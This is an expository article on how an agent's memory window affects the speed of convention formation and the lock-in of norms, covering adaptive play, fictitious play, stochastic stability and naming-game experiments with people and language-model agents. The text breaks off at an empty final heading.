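# How the length of an agent's memory affects the stability and manipulability of norms

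## Conventions, norms and the memory window

A norm is a shared rule of behaviour in a group. Many norms develop without anyone designing them, through repeated interactions between individuals who each react to what others have recently done. The length of each individual's memory can affect how quickly the group agrees on a norm, how stable that agreement is, and how few determined dissenters can replace it. Economists and physicists have studied these questions using mathematical models since the 1990s, and later with groups of people. More recently, researchers have studied populations of language-model agents, programs whose choices come from a large language model that receives the agent's history as text.

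### Coordination and conventions

The simplest setting is a coordination game. Two people want to dine together at restaurant A or restaurant B, and neither cares which. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Other goes to A | Other goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Go to B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meeting at A is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Meeting at B is another, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, in which a convention is an arbitrary and self-perpetuating solution to a recurring problem of this kind. Driving on the right is arbitrary because driving on the left would work equally well, and it perpetuates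 itself because a lone driver on the left would crash.

The naming game extends the same problem to a whole population with many options. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) ran it with people recruited on the web. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both earned $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't. Players then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner, without learning who anyone was or how many others were playing. Nobody was paid for group-wide agreement, but well-mixed populations, where any two members are equally likely to meet, still reached it. In groups of 24, everyone was using one name by rounds 20 to 22. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) gave language-model agents much the same task, with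 ten letters in place of names and payoffs of +100 and −50 points.

### Norms of cooperation

Some norms ask people to do something that they would individually rather not do. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, meaning a game in which each player gains by defecting although all would be better off cooperating. With illustrative numbers:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
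|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (here 3), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the payoff for cooperating alone (0). Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

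Memory should matter differently in the two games because of their payoffs. Suppose an agent uses its record to estimate the probability p that its next partner will choose A in the coordination game. Choosing A yields p on average and choosing B yields 1 − p, so the better choice depends on whether the estimate from the record is above or below one half. Now let p be the probability that a partner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates. Cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting yields exactly 1 more at every value of p, so no record of past behaviour, however long, can make cooperating the better choice in a single encounter.

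In a dilemma, memory lets players respond to past behaviour when they meet again. An agent that defects today gains one point, but a partner who remembers can defect tomorrow and reduce the agent's payoff from 2 to 1. Memory can also prolong retaliation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found both effects among language-model agents that faced the same partners repeatedly. Most models cooperated more with a record of two rounds than with none, but longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. The initial increase is not general, since *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors...* (Hishiki and Arita, 2026) found that even a minimal memory sharply reduced cooperation. Applying results about conventions to cooperation therefore requires separate evidence.

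The boundary between the two is less clean than the tables suggest. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), an established norm of cooperation changes what people prefer. Someone who expects others to cooperate, and believes that they think everyone ought to, may come to prefer mutual cooperation to defecting alone. The dilemma then becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, and a record of how many people comply matters again. But Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, separate beliefs about what others do from beliefs about what others think one ought to do. The norm rests on both, and a list of past moves is at best indirect evidence of the latter. Mackie (2018), in *Social Norms of Coordination and Cooperation*, reports that the sharp distinction is often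 difficult to apply to actual practices. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, uses "norm" in a broad sense that covers both cases, for any pattern that holds because everyone wants to conform when they expect the others to.

### The memory window

The memory window, M, is how many of its most recent interactions an agent can use when it makes a decision. Once the window is full, each new interaction replaces the oldest.

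The simplest rule that uses such a record is to copy the behaviour seen most often in the last M interactions. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, built their model of changing conventions on it. Copying the majority here is plain self-interest. With the payoffs that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used, a letter that makes up a share b of the partners' recent choices has an expected payoff of

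$$100b - 50(1-b) = 150b - 50,$$

which rises with b, so the most frequent letter is always the best bet.

Take an agent with M = 5 that has so far seen only A. Its partners then show it a mixture of A and B:

| New observation | Record, oldest first | Count of A and B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | A A A A A | 5 and 0 | A |
| B | A A A A B | 4 and 1 | A |
| A | A A A B A | 4 and 1 | A |
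| B | A A B A B | 3 and 2 | A |
| B | A B A B B | 2 and 3 | B |
| A | B A B B A | 2 and 3 | B |
| A | A B B A A | 3 and 2 | A |

The first B has no effect, but three Bs in four observations switch the agent to B, and two As then switch it back to A.

Suppose instead that everyone around the agent switches from A to B at once and for good. After k new observations, the record holds k Bs and M − k As, so the agent switches as soon as k exceeds M/2. With an odd window, this takes (M + 1)/2 observations, which is three when M = 5 and 51 when M = 101. An even window can produce a tie. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), an agent keeps its current behaviour when there is a tie, so a window of 100 also takes 51 observations.

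The longer memory that causes this switching lag also makes an agent more resistant to noise. If one observation in ten is a random B in a population that follows A, an agent with M = 1 picks the wrong behaviour a tenth of the time, while an agent with M = 5 does so less than 1% of the time. In a real population the lag is longer, because the neighbours are also slow to switch and old behaviour keeps entering the record during the change.

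The same memory length M can mean different amounts of evidence in different papers, because observations are counted differently across models. In the model of Centola and colleagues, one agent in each pair speaks and the other listens, and only the listener updates its record, so an agent needs about 102 interactions to collect 51 observations. In the model of Shymanski and colleagues, each agent records its whole neighbourhood at every step, including the current one, so an agent with four neighbours and M = 5 weighs 24 observations.

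Payoffs also affect the lag. If B is worth 2 and A is worth 1, an agent that has seen A 60% of the time expects 0.6 from A and 0.8 from B, so it chooses B even though B is rarer. Weighing payoffs this way shortens the lag after a complete change from three observations to two when M = 5, and from 51 to 34 when M = 101.

The rule describes people fairly well. Centola and colleagues found that windows of 9 to 13 interactions correctly predicted about 80% of their participants' choices, and no alternative they tried did better. I would not treat 9 to 13 as a very precise estimate, though, because once a group has a convention, a wide range of windows will predict that a player follows it.

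### Five things that "longer memory" can mean

Papers on this subject use "longer memory" for several different changes to an agent, and these need not have the same effect.

Raising M lets an agent store more observations. An agent can also consult more of those it has stored. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) introduced adaptive play, a model in which agents respond to a random sample of s observations from the record. The majority rule above is the special case s = M. Consider an agent with 101 stored observations, of which the latest 20 are B and the rest A. It will choose A if it consults all of them, but if it draws five at random, it has about a 5% chance of finding a majority of Bs. Small samples can therefore lead a few agents to switch early by chance, even when M is large. The distinction is less clear for language-model agents, because the whole window is in the prompt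 but the model may not give every line equal weight.

A third possibility is to discount the past more slowly. Here old observations fade and never drop out at a fixed age. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (2020) gives the usual formula, in which the weight on behaviour j at time t is

$$p_j(t) = (1-\beta)\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty}\beta^{\tau-1}\,\omega_j(t-\tau),$$

where ω equals 1 if the observed player chose j at that time and 0 otherwise, and β lies between 0 and 1. The closer β is to 1, the longer the past counts. After a long run of A, k observations of B carry a combined weight of 1 − β^k. An agent that follows the heavier side switches after four observations when β = 0.8 and after 69 when β = 0.99. Some papers write the same idea the other way round: in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) the parameter α measures memory loss, and α =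 0 keeps the entire history at full strength. Classic fictitious play, in which players respond to the frequencies of everything they have seen, is another case without discounting, as *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011) points out. Its lag grows with the age of the convention, so that after 1,000 observations of A the agent needs 1,001 of B.

An agent can also keep a summary instead of a record, and a small summary can either lose the past quickly or preserve it indefinitely. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (2017) describes the older, minimal form of the naming game, in which each agent holds a list of words without counts. A speaker utters a random word from its list. If the listener lacks the word, it adds it. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete everything else. An agent that has heard A a thousand times may therefore hold just the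 word A, and hearing B twice in a row is enough to erase it. In contrast, a single bit can permanently record whether a partner has ever defected. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) formally distinguishes finite recall, which depends only on the last R periods, from finite memory, which needs only a fixed number of internal states but may depend on events from any earlier period.

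Finally, an agent can keep separate records about particular partners. The players in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment never knew whom they had met, so they could only keep a record of the population as a whole. The agents in the experiments by Liu and colleagues could respond to how known opponents had behaved, as reciprocity requires. But keeping separate records leaves an agent with less evidence about each partner. An agent with 20 partners needs at least 60 encounters to observe each one three more times.

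An assistant with persistent memory (information it stores outside the current conversation and can use in later ones) could have a longer memory in one or more of these senses.

### What researchers measure

Time to agreement is the number of interactions, usually counted per agent, before the whole population follows one convention. It is easy to confuse with the time a population takes to stop changing. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured how soon their networks stopped changing, and some did so quickly without reaching agreement, with several letters still in use.

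Lock-in is the persistence of an established norm after errors, or after a better alternative has appeared. Researchers can measure it by how long the norm survives or by how many errors it takes to dislodge it. For the single agent with M = 5 above, it takes three errors within one window. In a population, the number also depends on whether the same agents encounter the errors close together.

A convention can be overturned deliberately by a committed minority, a group of agents that always show one behaviour, whatever they observe. The critical mass is the smallest share of such agents that overturns an established convention within the period studied. The time limit matters because, in the model of Centola and colleagues, the population can leave every state except the one in which everybody has adopted the minority's behaviour, so even a tiny minority would win given unlimited time. In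 their simulations, agents had an average of 1,000 interactions each, and the critical mass was the smallest share that produced complete adoption in at least 99% of runs. In their experiment with people, success meant winning over more than half of the uncommitted participants. Shymanski and colleagues required only half of the entire population, including the committed agents, and this lower requirement alone would make their thresholds smaller.

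## How memory length affects the speed of agreement

An agent with a long memory is slow to adapt after the agents around it change their behavior. Before a group has any convention, longer memory speeds agreement by giving each agent a better estimate of which option is ahead, but slows it by making agents respond to choices that others have since abandoned. With very little memory, agents can keep switching to match each other's last moves and never agree.

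### Adaptive play

Young's model of adaptive play shows how that chase happens and what ends it. In each period, one player is picked at random from a large population for each role in the game. A shared record holds the last M plays. Each player samples s of them at random, without replacement, and treats the frequencies in that sample as the probabilities of what the other player will do. The player then chooses a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities, and picks at random among ties. The new play then enters the record. Young also let players make occasional mistakes, which matter for lock-in, but here everyone chooses a best response.

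Suppose that in the restaurant game with M = s = 1, the row player went to A and the column player went to B. In the next period, the row player sees that the last column player chose B and goes to B, while the column player sees that the last row player chose A and goes to A. They miss each other again, and the same reasoning makes them keep switching restaurants and missing each other forever.

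A record of three plays is enough to break it when each player samples one of them at random, because the two players can then respond to different plays. The table shows one route to agreement on A, with the row player's choice first in each pair.

| Record, oldest first | Chance that both choose A next |
|---|---|
| AB, BA, AB | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 |
| BA, AB, AA | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 |
| AB, AA, AA | 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 |
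| AA, AA, AA | 1 |

The chance of all three steps is about 7%, and the matching route to B is equally likely, so the players have about a 13% chance of settling within three periods. If they fail, they keep getting new chances, and the probability that they are still unsettled falls towards zero.

In the last row, every sample that a player can draw shows A, so nobody has a reason to choose B again. In the model, a convention is a record filled with the same move. In the words of the statistician Cosma Shalizi, everyone has been making that move "for as long as anyone can remember". A longer record therefore raises the minimum time needed to reach a convention, because filling it takes M matching plays in a row.

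But a longer memory alone doesn't break the cycle. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, gives an example with two players who each decide whether to yield. They earn nothing if both yield or if neither does. If exactly one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets √2. If both players consult the whole record (s = M) and their choices matched in every recorded play, they have identical evidence, so they choose alike and fail again. Because √2 is irrational, the two options never tie, so the players never choose differently by chance and miscoordinate forever, whatever the value of M.

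The cycle also depends on both players moving at once. If one diner had stayed put while the other responded, they would have met immediately. According to Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, players in games of this type who respond only to the current situation still reach an equilibrium with probability 1, provided that each of them sometimes gets to revise alone. Random timing can therefore lead players to an equilibrium, as random sampling can, even with a memory of one play.

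### When adaptive play is sure to reach a convention

Young's theorem applies to games that are weakly acyclic. Start from any combination of actions and let one player at a time switch to a best response to what the others are currently doing. The game is weakly acyclic if, from every starting combination, some sequence of such switches leads to a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who deviated alone would lose by it. Let L(a) be the smallest number of switches that leads from combination a to a strict equilibrium, and let L be the largest of these numbers over all combinations. Adaptive play without mistakes then reaches a convention with probability 1 if

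$$s \le \frac{M}{L+2}.$$

In the restaurant game L = 1, because a single switch turns AB into either AA or BB. Players are therefore sure to agree if they consult at most a third of the record, so a record of 15 is long enough for samples of five.

The L + 2 comes from the proof, which constructs a possible sequence of samples that ends in a convention. First, all the players happen to sample the same s plays for s periods in a row, and their replies form a block of s identical plays. Each switch on the way to the equilibrium then takes another s periods, during which one player responds to the new block while the others keep sampling older plays. The record must be long enough to hold the original block, the first block of replies and L further blocks. This sequence can follow any record, so for some number of periods T and some probability p above zero, the players reach a convention within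 T periods with probability at least p. As Bokrantz explains, the chance that they have not reached one after r stretches of T periods is at most (1 − p)^r, which goes to zero as r grows.

The condition is sufficient, but players can also reach a convention without it. In an example that Dán takes from Young, two typists choose between keyboards D and Q. They earn 5 each if both choose D, 4 each if both choose Q, and nothing otherwise. With M = 4 and s = 2 the condition fails, because 2 is more than 4/3. Yet from any starting point the players can reach a record filled entirely with D or entirely with Q, and these are the only records they can never leave. A sample with one D and one Q gives an expected payoff of 2.5 for D and 2 for Q, so a player who sees even one D chooses D. If half of each role's recorded choices are D, a player draws two Qs with probability only 1/6, and both players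 choose D with probability 25/36, or about 69%.

Small samples can therefore make a better option spread faster than simple copying would. Sandholm (2000), in *Almost Global Convergence to p-Dominant Equilibrium*, studied a population whose members sample k others and best-respond. If an option is the best response whenever at least one of the k sampled opponents uses it, and a positive share of the population starts with it, then the probability that everyone ends up using it can be made as close to 1 as desired by making the population large enough. With k = 2 and a starting share of 10%, 19% of samples contain the option at least once, so its share almost doubles in one round. Larger samples are more likely to contain the option, but one user is then a smaller share of the sample, so the option needs a larger advantage to be the best response. With k = 5, its payoff must be more than four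 times its rival's for one user to be enough.

Later work extended Young's theorem. In plain adaptive play, players who have several equally good responses choose among them at random, so they can drift away from an equilibrium that isn't strict. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, removed this problem with biased adaptive play, in which a player whose sample is consistent with a target equilibrium repeats the most recent action from it. For games in which all N players receive the same payoff, Melo and Ribeiro (2008), in *Emerging coordination in infinite team Markov games*, give the condition for this version as M ≥ s(N + 2). With samples of five, two players need a record of 20 plays and ten players need 60. Bokrantz also describes a variant by the economist Sjaak Hurkens in which players may draw the same play more than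 once, so two players can end up with different samples even when s = M, unlike in the yielding example.

The restriction to weakly acyclic games excludes very few games that have a pure equilibrium (one without randomised choices). The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had shown that no simple adaptive rule finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, proved that in almost every large game with a pure equilibrium, best-response switches lead to it from every other combination of actions. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) extends this result to games with many actions, and points out that Young's dynamic therefore succeeds in all but a vanishingly small fraction of them.

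None of these theorems guarantees that agreement will come soon. The probability p in Young's proof can be tiny. Arieli and Young found that in weakly acyclic games the time to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with the size of the population (*Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, 2016). The condition also limits how much of the record an agent consults, but doesn't specify how long the record should be. An agent that follows the majority of its whole window has s = M, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Such agents can still agree if each keeps its own record, because they have met different partners and so have different evidence.

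### Fixed windows, fictitious play and forgetting

Speed also depends on how much a new observation can change an agent's estimate. Let p be the agent's estimate of the share of others who choose A, and let o be the latest observation, equal to 1 for A and 0 for B. The three main ways of keeping a record update p as follows:

| Rule | Change in p after a new observation | Weight of the new observation |
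|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | (o − oldest observation) / M | 1/M |
| Fictitious play | (o − p) / t | 1/t, where t counts all observations so far |
| Exponential forgetting | (1 − β)(o − p) | 1 − β |

With M = 20 or β = 0.95, a new observation always has a weight of 5%. Under fictitious play, it has a weight of 5% at the 20th observation and 0.1% at the 1,000th. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* notes that because this weight shrinks, where fictitious play starts has a crucial influence on where it ends up, and if behaviour cycles, each cycle takes longer than the last. Exponential forgetting avoids both problems because the weight stays the same. It also needs less storage than a fixed window. The agent only has to remember p, whereas with a fixed window it must remember the order of its observations to know which one drops out next.

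Fictitious play can even fail to produce agreement in the restaurant game. Suppose the row player starts with imaginary observations that give a weight of 1 to A and 1.5 to B, while the column player's give 1.5 to A and 1 to B. The row player goes to B and the column player to A. Each adds what they saw, so the row player's weights become 2 and 1.5, the column player's become 1.5 and 2, and they swap restaurants. The next observations make them swap back, and this continues indefinitely. Each player's estimate of the probability that the other will choose A gets ever closer to one half, yet they never eat together. Melo and Ribeiro point out that in games with common payoffs, fictitious play is sure to converge in beliefs but not in behaviour.

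Perepelitsa (2019), in *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations*, found that agents that forgot faster also learned faster in games where one action is best whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma that action is defection, so the result concerns how fast agents learn to defect. The agents choose each action with a probability proportional to the rewards they have accumulated from it. If they never forget, the totals keep growing and each new payoff matters less, so learning slows down roughly as 1/(1 + t). If old rewards fade, the totals stay bounded and learning doesn't slow down in this way. The result doesn't show that forgetting speeds up the choice between two equally good conventions, which is a different kind of game.

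### How fast a small lead grows

This subsection uses this reference's own calculation to show how the length of a fixed window affects that choice. It assumes a large, well-mixed population with two equally good conventions, A and B. At every step, each agent observes one randomly chosen member of the population and then adopts the majority behaviour in its last M observations. Let d(t), A's lead at step t, be the share of agents choosing A minus one half.

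A single observation affects an agent's choice only if the other M − 1 observations are evenly split. When the population is close to half and half and M is odd, this has probability

$$\frac{S}{M} = \binom{M-1}{(M-1)/2}\,2^{-(M-1)}.$$

Each of the last M leads therefore affects the next one with this weight:

$$d(t+1) = \frac{S}{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1} d(t-i).$$

S is the slope of the chance that a window shows a majority for A, measured where A's share of choices is one half. It measures how much the majority rule amplifies a steady lead. If A has had 51% of choices for a long time, about 51.9% of agents will see a majority for A when M = 5, and about 58% will when M = 101. But if the same lead has only just appeared, it moves the next round of choices by 0.38 percentage points when M = 5 and by only 0.08 points when M = 101, because the rest of the window still holds old, evenly split observations.

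To find the net effect, suppose that the lead grows by a constant factor λ with each observation. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$1 = \frac{S}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda^{-i},$$

and the growth rate is the natural logarithm of λ.

| Window M | Amplification S | Weight of each past lead, S/M | Growth rate per observation | Observations for the lead to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | never |
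| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 2.19 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 2.71 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| 101 | 8.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 9.1 |

The lead grows fastest with M = 5, but the rate varies little between M = 3 and M = 11. The windows of 9 to 13 interactions that best described people in the experiment by Centola and colleagues give rates of 0.21 to 0.19. Growth is clearly slower only with much longer windows. For large M, the growth rate is roughly 0.8/√M, so quadrupling a long window halves the rate.

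At M = 1, agents copy the last choice they saw. If 51% of the population chooses A, on average 51% will choose A at the next step, so only chance can move the population towards agreement. In a population of 10,000, chance typically creates a lead of about half a percentage point at the start. Growing that lead to ten points takes about 13 observations per agent with M = 5 and about 39 with M = 101. With M = 1, reaching agreement takes thousands of observations per agent.

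These figures are based on a simplified model in which all agents update at the same time, nobody makes errors, and the lead is small. A coin flip settles ties, which matters only for even windows. Under this rule, a window of 2 does no better than a window of 1, because the coin flip cancels any benefit from the second observation. A window of 4 has a growth rate of 0.17.

The calculation also assumes that agents start with full records. Agents that start with empty records behave at first as if they had short windows, whatever their capacity. If they never forget anything, the same reasoning gives a growth rate of about 0.15 after 16 observations and about 0.07 after 100. Unlimited memory therefore slows agreement only a little in a group that agrees quickly, but more in one that has already been divided for a long time.

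### Simulations that varied memory

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, tested the effect of memory directly by simulating 100 agents with random starting choices. Two agents met at each iteration, and each earned 1 if their choices matched and lost 1 if they didn't. An agent switched when the other option had earned it more in total over the period it remembered.

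Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this rule is equivalent to following the majority when there are two options. An agent that plays A earns 1 if its partner chose A and −1 if its partner chose B, so it can infer its partner's choice from its payoff. Either way, the difference between the totals for A and B moves by one towards the partner's choice.

For each memory length, they ran 4,000 trials of 800 iterations and counted those in which more than 85% of agents ended up with the same choice. Each agent took part in an average of 16 encounters per trial. They concluded that "it pays to forget", although agents need some minimal memory. The best results came when agents remembered the last 200 to 300 iterations of the whole system, or about four to six of their own encounters.

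With windows near the upper end of this range, n agents reached complete agreement in fewer than 3n log n iterations as the population grew. These short windows are close to optimal, because no rule based only on an agent's own history can do better than the order of n log n. An agent that starts with the wrong choice can't correct it until it has met another agent, and it takes on the order of n log n iterations for every agent to do so.

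The simulations' optimum of four to six encounters only weakly confirms the growth-rate calculation, which gives an optimum of M = 5. The calculated rates barely differ between M = 3 and M = 11, and the simulated agents, unlike those in the calculation, updated at different times, started with empty records and kept their current choice after a tie. The tie rule probably explains why the minimum useful memory in the simulations was two encounters, although the calculation gives no growth at M = 2. Under this rule, an agent that remembers two encounters switches only if both partners disagreed with it, so its own choice counts as a third observation.

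Other experiments by Shoham and Tennenholtz show that the effect of forgetting depends on which observations an agent forgets. With full memory, 3,010 of the 4,000 trials succeeded. When agents erased their records every time they switched, and only then, 3,298 succeeded. Erasing records at fixed intervals instead slowed agreement, and shorter intervals slowed it more, because agents often had to decide with hardly any evidence.

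They also made agents wait between updates. Waiting always slowed agreement when agents had full memory, but once the delay exceeded about 100 iterations, agents did better using only what they had seen since their last update. By then, much of their older information was about choices that other agents had already changed.

More options slowed agreement only modestly. Shoham and Tennenholtz had to more than quadruple the number of options to halve the number of successful trials. They confirmed the basic pattern with limited memory.

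The same rule performed very differently in a prisoner's dilemma. In theory, it eventually leads to cooperation, because mutual defection had a negative payoff in Shoham and Tennenholtz's version and agents abandon an action when its total payoff falls below that of the alternative. In the simulations, though, it was so slow that they considered it useless for most practical purposes.

In the minimal naming game, agents store a list of words without counts, so there is no memory window to lengthen. In *Strategies for fast convergence in semiotic dynamics*, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues instead varied which remembered word a speaker uses. The table shows roughly how the total number of interactions before agreement grows with the number of agents, N. In the last row, a and b are constants.

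| Word the speaker uses | Interactions until agreement |
|---|---|
| A random word from its list | N^1.5 |
| The last word it recorded | N^2 |
| The last word that led to a match, or the last recorded word if it has never had a match | aN^1.3 + bN |

Always using the last recorded word works well at first because agents spread fewer words more widely, but it later becomes the slowest strategy. Baronchelli and colleagues explain this by the same balance that produces zero growth at M = 1. A word is as likely to lose a user in the next interaction as to gain one, so its share follows an unbiased random walk. An agent that instead returns to its last successful word ignores newer words that have not yet worked, which gives already common words an advantage.

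The fastest strategy, in which speakers prefer their last successful word, also needs the least storage. The maximum length of the average agent's list grows as N^0.3 under this strategy, where N is the population size, compared with N^0.5 when speakers choose at random. Ignoring constant factors, that is 16 words instead of 100 in a population of 10,000.

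## How memory length affects lock-in

Members of a group occasionally break an agreed convention by mistake. If enough mistakes happen close together, other members take them for a change in behaviour and follow. Agents that consult more observations are harder to mislead this way, so their conventions last longer, whether useful or outdated.

### How errors overturn a convention

In adaptive play without errors, a record containing only A stays that way forever. If each player instead picks the wrong restaurant with a small probability e, whatever the sample shows, play can eventually move from any record to any other, so no convention is permanent.

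Two mistakes can shift the norm from A to B when the record holds 12 plays, all of them A, and each player samples four. Suppose two row players choose B by mistake within a few periods of each other. Column players respond to what row players did, so a column player whose sample includes both mistakes sees two As and two Bs, and flips a coin. If several column players in succession draw both mistakes and their coins land on B, the record fills with Bs in the column role. Row players then sample those and choose B too. Everyone after the second mistake is best-responding, so the shift needs no more errors. It does need lucky samples and coin flips, but their probability doesn't shrink as errors become rarer. One mistake in each role would not have been enough, because each side would have seen only one B in four.

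The number of errors needed depends on the payoffs. In the keyboard game from the previous section, matching on D pays 5 and matching on Q pays 4, so D is a best response when Ds make up at least 4/9 of the sample, and Q is a best response when Qs make up at least 5/9.

| Sample s | Errors needed to leave Q | Errors needed to leave D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
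| 20 | 9 | 12 |

With s = 10, the chance per period of leaving Q is proportional to e⁵ and the chance of leaving D is proportional to e⁶. Over a long time the population must leave each convention equally often, so it spends more time in the one that it leaves less easily. The share of time spent in D is about

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + c\,e^6} = \frac{1}{1 + c\,e},$$

where c is a constant that depends on M and s. As e approaches zero, this share approaches 1. A convention is stochastically stable if its long-run share of time stays above zero in this limit, and here only D qualifies. With three or more conventions, the comparison covers whole routes. For each convention, one finds the set of transitions that leads there from all the others with the fewest errors in total, and the convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

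Young proved the general theorem behind this method. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached similar conclusions from a model without a stored record. Their players belong to a finite population and adjust to how well each option is currently doing. Occasional random changes of strategy, called mutations, replace the errors in Young's model. The number of mutations needed to leave a convention therefore grows with the population size, not the sample size. In a population of 100, moving from Q to D takes about 45 mutations. In Young's model it takes five errors when s = 10, regardless of population size.

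In two-option games like these, both models select the risk-dominant convention, the one whose option is the best response to an even split. This convention doesn't always pay the most. Suppose A pays 5 if the other player also chooses A and nothing otherwise, while B pays 4 if the other player chooses B and 3 if they choose A. A is then a best response only if at least two thirds of the sample is A. Leaving B therefore takes about twice as many errors as leaving A, so the population spends most of its time in B, although everyone would earn more in A.

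Selection of the risk-dominant convention also requires a minimum of memory. In *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning*, Wicks and Greenwald (2012) calculated the exact long-run shares for records and samples of up to four. In the keyboard game with M = s = 1, typists spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations, so they are mismatched half the time and D has no advantage over Q. In another coordination game, the risk-dominant convention was the only stochastically stable outcome whenever s was at least 2. Young's result assumes that players consult no more than half of the record, but Wicks and Greenwald suggest this restriction may be unnecessary.

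Wicks and Greenwald also studied a couple who want to go out together but disagree about whether to see ballet or football. With M = s = 2, the couple spend a third of their time at the ballet, a third at the football, and a third in a repeating cycle that includes periods when they go to different events. For almost every other combination of M and s, they divide their time equally between the two conventions. When the researchers changed the payoffs to favour the ballet, it became the only stochastically stable outcome once s reached 3.

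All these comparisons assume that errors are equally likely in every convention. With s = 10, if typists err 5% of the time when D is established but only 1% of the time when Q is, the wait to leave D is on the order of 64 million periods and the wait to leave Q is on the order of 10 billion, so Q, the worse keyboard, prevails in the long run.

### How long the wait is

Let p be the share of contrary observations that makes a player switch. Leaving the convention takes about ps errors close together, so the waiting time is of order

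$$e^{-ps}.$$

The table gives this figure in periods, for p = 1/2.

| Sample s | Errors needed | e = 0.10 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 3.2 million | 10 billion |
| 20 | 10 | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 10²⁰ |

At one play per second and an error rate of 5%, a convention lasts about seven minutes if players sample four plays, 37 days if they sample ten, and more than 300,000 years if they sample 20. Every two plays added to the sample multiply how long the convention lasts by 20, the reciprocal of the error rate.

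In the keyboard game, longer samples widen the gap between the error counts, so D's long-run share of time gets closer to 1. But they also make a population stuck with Q wait longer before it benefits.

### The sample and the stored record

The formula depends on the sample size s but not on the memory length M. Players who sample four plays can be misled by two errors whether the record holds 12 plays or 100. A longer record keeps each error for longer, but any one sample is less likely to include it, and these two effects cancel out. While the convention holds, the chance that a sample of four contains exactly two errors is 6e²(1 − e)² for every M, or 1.4% at an error rate of e = 0.05.

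The convention is harder to overturn when the record is longer. A player who has been misled adds one B to the record, which is a twelfth of a short record but only a hundredth of a long one, and Bs must fill about half the record to overturn the convention.

A simplified model, not taken from any of these papers, makes it possible to separate the two effects. One population shares a record of M plays and has two equally good options. In each period, one agent samples s plays without replacement and follows the majority, or does the opposite with probability e. The new play replaces a randomly chosen old one instead of the oldest. If the record holds i Bs, let F be the probability that the next play is B. The number of Bs rises with probability u = F(1 − i/M) and falls with probability d = (1 − F)i/M. The average time to go from i Bs to i + 1 is then

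$$T_i = \frac{1}{u_i} + \frac{d_i}{u_i}\,T_{i-1}.$$

Adding these times from zero Bs up to an even split gives the following waits, in periods, for e = 0.05.

| Record M | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 740 | 3,100 |
| 20 | 4,600 | 49,000 |
| 40 | 83,000 | 7.2 million |

Leaving the convention takes two errors when s = 3 and three when s = 5, so the formula gives waits on the order of 400 and 8,000 for any record length M. But the calculated waits depend heavily on M. With s = 3, doubling M from 10 to 20 plays lengthens the wait about sixfold, and doubling it again to 40 lengthens it about 18-fold.

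The formula still holds when errors are very rare. Once e is far below 1/M, the record seldom contains even one error, and halving e multiplies the wait by four when s = 3 and by eight when s = 5, at every M. Stochastic stability concerns this limit, so record length doesn't affect which convention it selects, provided the record is long enough for the sample size. At realistic error rates, though, giving agents a longer record strengthens lock-in even if they consult no more of it than before. For agents that follow the majority of their whole window, s = M, so a longer window combines the effects of a larger sample and a longer record.

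### Are these waits too long to matter?

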